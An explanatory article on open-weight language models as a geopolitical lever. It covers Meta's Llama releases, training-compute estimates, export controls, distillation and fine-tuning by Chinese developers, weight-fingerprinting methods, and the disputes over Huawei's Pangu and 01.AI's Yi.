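# Open-weight AI models as a geopolitical lever: Llama, Chinese developers and government restrictions

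## Open weights and who can withhold them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, as a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, became the best-known publisher of such models in 2023 with its Llama family of language models. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have since published many of the most popular ones. Developers in one country can build products on a model from another, and officials in Washington and Beijing have considered restricting such releases. Whether a restriction would give a government power over its rivals depends first on what the file contains and who can stop its distribution.

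### What the file contains

A language model calculates which token, a short word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It turns each token in the text into a row of numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, in layer after layer until it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta has published, has 126 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The "405B" in its name stands for 405 billion parameters, the technical term for all the values that training sets. In practice, people use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably.

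A model's weights start as random values. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes pre-training on a huge body of general text, followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Meta published the weights from both stages. Another developer can take either version as a base model and create a derivative by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples.

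At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. Meta also offered an 8-bit version, which is half the size and can run on a single server (*Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024). A server of the kind Meta used has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all, which is enough for the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits.

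### What it costs to make

Training is the expensive part. Its usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people still use. When a token passes through a model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses N parameters performs about 2N operations. To work out how the weights should change, the computer then goes back through the same layers, at about twice the cost, because it must calculate corrections for the weights and also for the values that pass between layers. That adds 4N and makes 6N per token. For a training text of D tokens:

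C = 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (D). Six times 405 billion gives 2.43 trillion operations per token, and multiplying by 15.6 trillion tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a text with one another. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives a formula for that step. At the 8,192-token text length of Meta's main training run, attention adds only about 4 percent to the total.

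Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and got roughly 400 trillion operations per second out of each. At that rate, training takes about 67 days if nothing breaks. A single chip would need about 3,000 years. Producing a token with the finished model takes only one forward pass, which is 0.81 trillion operations, or two per parameter. Anyone who downloads the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it.

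A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token, and N in the formula is the number it uses. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a later Meta model, stores 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, so its N is 17 billion. *UberWeb* (2026) counts parameters this way in its compute estimates for a range of open models. One of them, Trinity Large, also has 400 billion parameters in total but uses 13 billion per token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a twenty-ninth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, although the two models' files are nearly the same size.

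### Open weights, open source and API access

Meta called Llama "open source", a software term that fits model weights badly. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A weights file contains no source code. A reader cannot tell how the model works by looking through 405 billion numbers, and the file does not include the data or the full procedure that produced them.

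The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also publishes *The Open Source AI Definition*. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that developers provide enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the OSPO Alliance (2025), the Llama, Mixtral and Granite model families do not comply. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" because many "open" releases leave out the data or the code. This omission affects leverage because a company with the weights can run and alter that model for as long as it likes, but cannot produce next year's model from them alone.

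Closed models run only on the developer's machines or those of a cloud company the developer has chosen. Customers use them through an application programming interface (API), sending text over the internet and receiving the model's output. The provider can log what they send, raise the price, refuse a request, close an account or retire the model. A developer has none of these powers over people who run its open weights themselves. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that developers who publish weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate how people use the model. Meta advertised this as a benefit, since users of Llama 3.1 could run it anywhere without sharing data with Meta.

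As an intermediate option, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, as Meta tried with the original Llama, or release a model in stages.

### The Llama releases

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) offered models of 7 to 65 billion parameters under a noncommercial licence, and Meta decided case by case who could have the weights. The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, with no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests. The requests led GitHub, the code-hosting site, and Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, to remove material, but they could not remove the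 copies on private machines.

A model's size makes some difference to how easily authorities can restrict its use. The NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where an authority can at least find an operator to contact. There is no comparable operator when someone runs a 16-gigabyte model on a laptop.

Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research, and on 18 July 2023 the company released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had by then received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Llama 3.1 included a 405-billion-parameter model, which took almost fifty times as much compute to train as the largest Llama 2 model. At that time, Meta counted more than 300 million downloads of all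 Llama versions.

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced three Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and let anyone download the weights of two, Scout and Maverick. Meta said the third, Behemoth, was still in training, and it never released that model's weights. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta had used its outputs to help train the smaller Maverick, a method known as distillation. In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark.

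### Stock and flow

Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, as the leak showed, but developers can hold back models they have not yet published, as in the Behemoth decision. A law on releases can therefore affect models that are still unpublished. The NTIA similarly concluded that any restriction on weights would be most effective for models not yet in wide circulation.

The power to withhold new models depends on how quickly those already released lose their value, and for some purposes they lose it quickly. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, part of a database that combines many tests into one capability score, ranks the model 169th of 248, down from second of 67 at its release. The model gets 51 percent right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while the best model gets 97 percent. A company that had nothing newer than Llama 3.1 would struggle to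 compete today, even though its copy works as well as it did in July 2024.

The decline is only relative, so it matters much more to someone who needs to match a rival than to someone who needs a model good enough for a given task, such as sorting customer complaints or writing convincing fraudulent emails. The old file remains useful for such tasks, except where defenders have since adapted. Withholding future models could therefore, in principle, slow a competitor while doing almost nothing about the misuse of models already in circulation. Arguments for restriction often rest on both slowing competitors and preventing misuse, and each aim needs separate evidence.

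### Export controls and the Entity List

Governments have an established way to keep supplies from a rival: export controls, which are laws that forbid the transfer of certain goods, software or technology to foreigners or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Some of its rules depend on the item and its destination. In October 2022, for example, Washington imposed controls on the most powerful chips for training language models and on chipmaking equipment (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Other rules depend on the recipient. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and exporters need a licence to send them items that the rules cover. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers a catalogue of controlled technologies.

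Export controls suit chips, which have a buyer and a delivery address. Because a weights file on a public website has neither, a government that wanted to keep it from one blacklisted company would have to keep it from everybody or make the developer check each applicant, as Meta did in February 2023.

### When availability is a lever

A supplier has leverage over others if they depend on the supply, the supplier can cut it off, and they have no equal substitute. If any of these conditions fails, a restriction may still inconvenience the people it targets, but they can ignore the threat of one.

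Dependence on open models is hard to measure because users run them on their own machines and, as Meinhardt and colleagues observe, no central source has the full picture. Download counts are a poor substitute, since someone who tried Llama for an afternoon adds as much to the 300 million as a company whose main product runs on it. A company can also depend heavily on a model without being exposed to pressure, if the version it already has is good enough. A business or national industry is exposed when its plans depend on continuing to receive new models.

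The developer is the first to decide whether to release a model's weights. Meta withheld its Behemoth model without a law requiring it to. A government that wants to use access to open weights as leverage needs legal authority over the developer and over every other developer in its jurisdiction whose release would serve the recipients equally well. It has no such authority over foreign developers.

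In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Llama as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, so an American government can no longer assume that users denied an American open model will have no alternative. Users can also turn to closed models, which are usually better, if the provider will serve them. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task; the International AI Safety Report (2025), in its November update, put the lag at less than a year. A customer who switches to a closed model, however, replaces a downloaded file that nobody can take away with a service that the provider can end.

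A developer denied a model can also train its own replacement, at a cost that the compute formula helps to estimate. The strength of the lever then depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one still available, and how long that gap lasts. If a rival's engineers would need four months to close the gap, withholding the model delays them by four months.

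## How one developer builds on another's model

If a supplier stops publishing its models, a developer's loss depends on what it took from that supplier. A company that copied only Llama's design can carry on as before, while one that retrains each new Llama for its own customers has to find another base model. Many products combine several kinds of borrowing, some of which leave traces in the weights that outsiders can measure.

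### Copying the design

A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how the attention step works. The plan fits in a short configuration file and a modest amount of code, and most open-weight releases include both. A developer who copies only the architecture starts with random weights and pays for all of the training, but needs fewer experiments because someone else has already found that a model of this shape trains well.

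Two models can therefore have similar architectures and no weights in common. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found no significant link between the weights in either pair, although the architectures are similar. If Meta or DeepSeek stopped releasing models, a developer who had copied only the architecture would keep its own model, could still train the next one, and would miss only the supplier's later design improvements.

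For very small models, a good design may be most of what a developer needs. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that a small laboratory trained from scratch for about $5,090 on the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Across four maths and coding tests, the model averaged 3.2 points more than Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. Alibaba's later Qwen3-1.7B scored another 15 points higher, so the laboratory had a model of its own, but at roughly the level of 2024.

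### Continuing the training

A developer can also load the published weights and resume next-token training on new text, such as Korean newspapers, legal documents or more text of all kinds. This saves the compute needed to repeat the supplier's training. Large companies do the same with their own models. Zhang and Goldstein list Qwen2.5-7B as a heavily retrained Qwen2-7B, and Llama 3.1 8B as a continuation of Llama 3 8B.

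A developer can change the size of the model it builds on. Pruning removes parts of a network before further training, and Meta used it to make Llama 3.2 1B from the 8B model. Upcycling makes the model larger. The developer copies blocks of an ordinary model several times, turns the copies into the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, and continues training until the copies differ. Alibaba built Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B this way from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

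If a supplier stops releasing models, a developer that built on its model keeps both the old base and its own derivative, and can continue training either. The text the developer collected also works with any other base model. But the training does not transfer, so moving to a newer base from another supplier means paying to train again.

### Fine-tuning

Developers typically fine-tune an existing model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of the behaviour they want. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Meta's 70B model this way. The second developer keeps almost all of the original model's general knowledge of language and the world, and adds a specialism or a style of answering.

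This route makes the borrower the most dependent on new releases, because the borrower contributes so little of the finished model. It also makes changing supplier easy, because the borrower in practice owns the examples and can use them with a different base model within days.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can have a different architecture and tokenizer because it learns only from the teacher's text. Its developer does not have to write good examples or discover by trial and error how to solve hard problems. The developer also does not need the teacher's weights, because it can get the text through an API. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models this way.

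Developers sometimes build on another company's model without planning to. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that web pages used to train its V3 base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

If a teacher model becomes unavailable, a developer that used it to train a student model still has the student and the teacher's saved outputs. It can use those outputs again to train a better base model, but it loses access to skills that only a newer teacher would have.

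### The R1 distilled models in numbers

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, along with six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned each Qwen or Llama base model on the same set of about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem with an intermediate version of R1 and kept the correct ones. The remaining samples covered writing, translation and other general tasks, and came partly from V3's training data.

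For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the formula C = 6 × N × D gives the cost of that step. Assume 5,000 tokens per sample and two passes through the data:

D = 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 = 8 × 10^9 tokens

C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning therefore added roughly 0.05 percent to the compute. Both runs have the same number of parameters, so this share depends only on the two token counts. DeepSeek's own figures are slightly higher than those assumed here, at 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens and two to three passes, which gives a share of 0.06 to 0.09 percent. At the speed Meta got from its H100 chips on its largest run, one eight-chip server would finish two passes of the fine-tuning in about a day and a half. At a third of that speed, it would take less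 than a week.

This figure leaves out the cost of the teacher model. Creating the samples took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, and the two stages of R1's own development took another 142,000 chip-hours. R1 was built on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another developer that downloads R1 benefits from this spending and can generate its own samples.

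DeepSeek reported these scores, in percent except for the Codeforces rating, which places a model on the scale of a programming contest site:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
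| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

In the same comparison, OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. Even the smallest student model beat GPT-4o on AIME, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA.

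The Llama-based 8B model and the Qwen-based 7B model performed similarly. The Qwen-based 32B model roughly matched the Llama-based 70B one with less than half the parameters. The two smallest Qwen bases had already had extra training in mathematics, so the results don't cleanly compare Meta with Alibaba. But DeepSeek could have published a competitive set of small reasoning models without Llama, so Llama already had a substitute for this purpose at the start of 2025.

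DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher model, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This version scored 47.0 percent on AIME, against 72.6 percent for the distilled one. At least at this size, a small developer with access to a strong model's outputs can thus get a better model by training on them than by running the expensive reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek added that progress beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

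### Shared formats and software

A weights file needs a program that reads it and does the calculations. In 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp to run Llama on ordinary computers. The program now runs Qwen, DeepSeek and many other model families, and people commonly distribute models for laptops in its file format, GGUF. Companies that serve many users at once rely on other open-source programs, which also support models from many developers.

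A new model that keeps to a familiar architecture and format works with these programs soon after its release, often immediately. Its developer doesn't have to write fast serving code for every kind of chip or persuade customers to install it. This doesn't depend on further releases from Meta, because the code is public and other people maintain it. Shared software also makes it easier for users to switch suppliers. An application that runs Llama can often run Qwen after its developer changes the model file and tests the result.

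### How researchers test ancestry

Publishers of derivatives often name the base model, but nothing in the model file requires them to. Researchers have therefore developed "fingerprinting" tests to check for traces of one model in another.

The quickest way to check whether one model was built on another is to compare their tokenizers, the lists of word pieces that models divide text into. A long identical list suggests that a developer borrowed the list, but not necessarily the weights, because developers can use another company's tokenizer with weights they trained themselves. Different lists don't rule out borrowed weights either, since a developer can attach a new tokenizer to them.

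Tests on outputs work even when the suspect model is available only through an API. Critics who suspected a model called Llama3-V of copying another, MiniCPM, tried a simple test by showing it rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones that MiniCPM could read. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an automated test that searches for prompts that make a particular base model consistently prefer one token over another, then checks whether the suspect has the same preferences. Across five base models and around 700 suspects, the method found most derivatives and raised almost no false alarms. However, it needs many samples or token-level responses, and a provider that limits queries can prevent testers from getting either.

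Similar outputs are also ambiguous evidence of shared weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite findings that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Models with no weights in common can resemble each other because of distillation or because they were trained on the same web pages.

Comparing the weights avoids this problem. Zhang and Goldstein start with the embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. What information each column carries depends on the random values that training started from, so independently trained models arrange their columns in unrelated ways, even when they are trained on the same text. But a derivative largely keeps its parent's arrangement.

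Their method takes the tokens that two models have in common and calculates the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing of columns that comes closest to this rotation and measures the agreement, c. For unrelated models and any one fixed pairing, c scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A perfect match gives c = n, where n is the number of columns. The probability of finding an agreement this good by chance is then approximately:

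p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for multiple comparisons, because the method searches all n! possible pairings for the best one. Zhang and Goldstein call two models related when p is below 2 × 10^−23.

As a control, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random starting points and two collections of text. Their test linked the models that shared a starting point but not those that shared only training text. The test also made no errors on LeaFBench, a benchmark for fingerprinting methods. REEF, an earlier method that compares the internal values models produce while reading, was right 89 percent of the time on the same benchmark. When its threshold was set to allow 1 percent false alarms, REEF found 63 percent of the derivatives. It also gave similarity scores above 0.8 to early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein suspect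 that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways.

The method can detect a copied model even when its columns have been reordered or rescaled, but the researchers acknowledge that other combinations of changes could escape it. Its perfect benchmark score therefore does not show that it would detect a copy someone was trying to hide.

### The dispute over Pangu

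On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Huawei called it the first large-scale model built entirely on its own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The model's origin therefore mattered beyond Huawei, because Ascend is China's leading domestic alternative to the Nvidia chips that the US government restricts.

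On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper alleging that Huawei had upcycled its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper measures how widely the weights spread around their average in four attention matrices of every layer. These values, plotted from the first layer to the last, form four curves for each model. The curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

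Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. Critics had found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's released files, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost. Such a notice is good evidence of borrowed code but does not show where the weights came from. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder.

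The HonestAGI measure is crude, since it reduces each matrix to a single number, but on LeaFBench it found 99 percent of derivatives at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested it and other measures on more than 110 pairs of models. It gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This overlap is a limited objection to the accusation against Huawei, because different-sized models, like independently trained ones, need not share any weights. Still, a correlation of 0.927 needs support from another kind of test.

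Zhang and Goldstein supplied it in August 2025. Pangu's tokenizer has 153,376 tokens and Qwen's has 151,665, and the two share 101,486. For the embeddings of those shared tokens, c was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120. Half the square of 3,862 is about 7.5 million, and correcting for the search over all pairings lowers that exponent by only about 39,000, so p is about 10^−3,222,000. The attention layers and other parts of the network also matched.

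A number this small rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show who copied whom. Zhang and Goldstein inferred the direction from the release dates, since Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu. An identical random starting point would also produce a match, but it is hard to see how two rival companies would have come to share one. Huawei very probably began with Alibaba's weights, despite its denial. Its Ascend chips may still have processed the 13 trillion tokens stated in its technical report. But if Huawei did start from Alibaba's weights, part of Pangu's quality would come from Alibaba's training, and the model would be weaker evidence that Huawei can build one like it alone.

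### Descendants several steps removed

Tracing Pangu was comparatively easy because the accusers already suspected a particular parent model and both models' weights were public. It would be harder to trace a model if one developer pruned Llama 3.1 8B, a second trained the result further on Korean text, a third averaged its weights with those of a sister model, and a fourth published the outcome under a new name.

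The trace weakens as a model is modified, though it can last surprisingly long. Zhang and Goldstein found a p-value of about 10^−3,630,000 when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with its official instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made from the 8B model by pruning and further training, the p-value was 10^−6,918, and the test could no longer match the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps. The evidence is weaker partly because the model is smaller and the formula understates the evidence in such cases. Both p-values are far below the threshold.

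Finding the right parent to test is often harder. These methods compare two models at a time, and a collection of 10,000 models contains about 50 million pairs. A positive result may also mean that the two models share a base, not that one is the parent of the other. Release dates help only if somebody published the intermediate versions. Chen and colleagues can distinguish some closely related models by comparing the main directions in their weight matrices, which shift with the amount and type of later training. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes other work that reconstructs family trees from weights and was tested on curated benchmarks and on real models such as Llama 2.

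Compression adds a practical obstacle. People often store weights with fewer bits each, in formats such as GGUF, and *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* lists support for such files as future work. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* that, in tests on representative model families, their fingerprint stays stable under this kind of compression and under pruning.

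These weight comparisons are impossible when a company offers its derivative only as a service. Investigators then have only the model's outputs to work from, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that it remains difficult to establish ancestry from those alone.

Distillation can hide a model's origins even when every file is public. A student model that starts from random values inherits no weights from its teacher, so comparing their weights would not reveal the connection. If the student is built on another developer's base model, the comparison is misleading because it reveals only the base. It would identify DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as a descendant of Llama but would not detect DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose outputs were used to train it to reason.

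## How much Chinese models have owed to Llama

Early Chinese language models borrowed from Llama in different ways. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's model and its architecture, and they link to two examples. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, a research project, took Meta's weights and trained them further on Chinese text. Yi, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, used Llama's design, but the company says it trained the weights from scratch. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca could not have existed without Meta's weights, whereas 01.AI would still have had a model, perhaps with some of its parts arranged differently.

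### Teaching Llama Chinese

Meta trained the original Llama almost entirely on English and other European languages. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the model had to read any other Chinese character as three or four separate bytes. That made Chinese text slow to process and hard to learn from. To fix this, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, trained a tokenizer on Chinese text and merged its tokens with Llama's, which expanded the vocabulary to 49,953. This cut one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16.

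They then loaded Meta's weights and continued the next-token training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. For a layer with weight matrix W, input x and output h:

h = Wx + BAx

W stays fixed, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. The new Chinese tokens also needed new rows in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The researchers trained those tables in full, and the tables account for most of the 2 to 6 percent of parameters they trained.

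The larger runs used 120 gigabytes of text, or roughly 20 billion tokens at three bytes per Chinese character and a little over half a token per character. That is less than 2 percent of the 1.4 trillion tokens in Meta's training set. The team used at most 48 of Nvidia's A40 chips. It then fine-tuned on a few million instructions, some of which it generated with ChatGPT, to produce a chatbot called Chinese Alpaca.

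The result was cheap but not very good. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Chinese start-up Baichuan, compared 13-billion-parameter models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four options each. Llama got 28.5 percent, barely better than guessing, Chinese Alpaca got 38.8, and Baichuan's own first model got 52.4. Chinese Alpaca also scored slightly lower than Llama on MMLU, a comparable English test, with 43.9 percent against 46.3. Baichuan had an interest in this comparison, but the gap in Chinese is wide. It had released its model in July 2023, less than five months after Meta announced Llama.

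Retraining Llama still appealed to people without a large cluster of chips, and Cui and his colleagues later retrained Llama 2 as well. But by the summer of 2023, a company that could afford to pretrain its own model already had little reason to build a Chinese product on Meta's weights.

### Llama's design with Chinese training

Those companies took the shape of the model instead. The smaller Baichuan 2 model and Alibaba's first Qwen-7B both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096, the same as Llama 7B. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Qwen Technical Report* that they adopted Llama's approach, and they list their changes, such as adding small constant terms, called biases, to part of the attention step. Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens extends one that another American company, OpenAI, had published.

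DeepSeek's first general-purpose models, with 7 and 67 billion parameters, also kept close to Llama's design. DeepSeek trained them on 2 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024). *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the Shanghai AI Laboratory followed Llama's design so that its model would work with the large amount of fast software already written for models with that structure. The laboratory still changed the layout of the weight matrices to make them easier to split across chips.

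These companies still had to pay for all of their own training. Baichuan trained its two second-generation models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 2.6 trillion tokens each. At six floating-point operations per parameter per token, the pair took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Baichuan used 1,024 of Nvidia's A800 chips and got more than 180 trillion operations per second out of each. At that rate, the two runs would occupy the whole cluster for about 20 days. This suggests that a company doing without Meta's smaller models in 2023 needed about a thousand chips for three weeks, plus the staff and the data.

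Qwen-14B took a similar amount of compute, less than a third of what Meta had used for Llama 2 70B. In Alibaba's own tests, it scored far higher than Llama 2 70B on C-Eval (72.1 percent to 50.1) and on a set of competition math problems (24.8 to 13.5). It was slightly behind on MMLU (66.3 to 69.8) and well behind on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks (53.4 to 64.9). In September 2023, Meta therefore still had the stronger open model for much work in English, but not for work in Chinese.

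Llama's structure has since become something like a standard design for open models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the code of language models in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. Llama supplies 80 core blocks of code to 47 other architectures, and DeepSeek-V3, in second place, supplies 13. The library's code for Alibaba's Qwen3, a 2025 model, differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional setting that is off by default.

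These counts exaggerate how much model designers copied. Since about 2024, the library's programmers have written new models as edits of older ones, so the code would reuse Llama's even if the designers had never looked at Llama. Türkoğlu therefore treats the counts as a measure of code reuse, not of influence on design. Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of the two families also showed that models whose code differs by only four lines can have completely different weights.

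### The dispute over Yi

In November 2023, people quarrelled publicly over the difference between copying a model's design and copying its weights. 01.AI, a company founded that year by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had released Yi in two sizes, with 6 and 34 billion parameters. A developer named Hartford, posting on Hugging Face as ehartford, pointed out that Yi's architecture was identical to Llama's except for the names of two tensors, or blocks of weights. Yi called them "ln1" and "ln2" instead of "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm". Hartford wanted the usual names restored so that software written for Llama would run Yi without changes.

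Chinese media treated the renaming as an attempt to hide something. 01.AI told them that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT (TechNode, 2023). Richard Lin, the company's open-source director, apologised on Hugging Face and said the team had renamed parts of the code during its training experiments and forgotten to change them back. He promised to restore Llama's names. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, Hartford called sharing architectures normal and added that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

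Nobody outside the company can check Lin's explanation. But the two new names would have hidden little, because anyone who opened the code could see the rest of the structure. The names also don't show where the weights came from.

The evidence suggests that 01.AI trained its own weights. *Yi* (2024), its technical report, acknowledges that the code is based on Llama's implementation and describes pretraining from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Training the 34B model on that many tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, three quarters of the compute used for Llama 2 70B. The model's dimensions also fit this account, since Yi-34B is 7,168 wide and no Llama model had that width. Code Llama 34B, the nearest in size, which Meta released in August 2023, is 8,192 wide. Yi's vocabulary has 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's. An engineer could adapt Llama's weights to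 fit different dimensions, but the critics produced no evidence that 01.AI had done so.

The dispute then turned to licences. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, a user named JosephusCheung took the switch to Llama's format to mean that Yi was now a derivative of Llama, and asked 01.AI to clarify its ownership of models derived from Yi. 01.AI replied that Yi used Llama's architecture but was not a derivative. That is correct if a derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights.

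In February 2024 the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by The Japan Times (2024), that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had built on it by "training its system with new data to make it more powerful". Most readers would conclude that 01.AI had started with Meta's weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, published a rebuttal pointing out that Meta had not invented the features that set Llama 2 apart from the original 2017 transformer, the design underlying nearly all language models. Google researchers had published two of them, in 2020 and 2023. The method for encoding each word's position in a text came from Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, in 2021. Meta had not released its training data or training code, so 01.AI had to produce its own.

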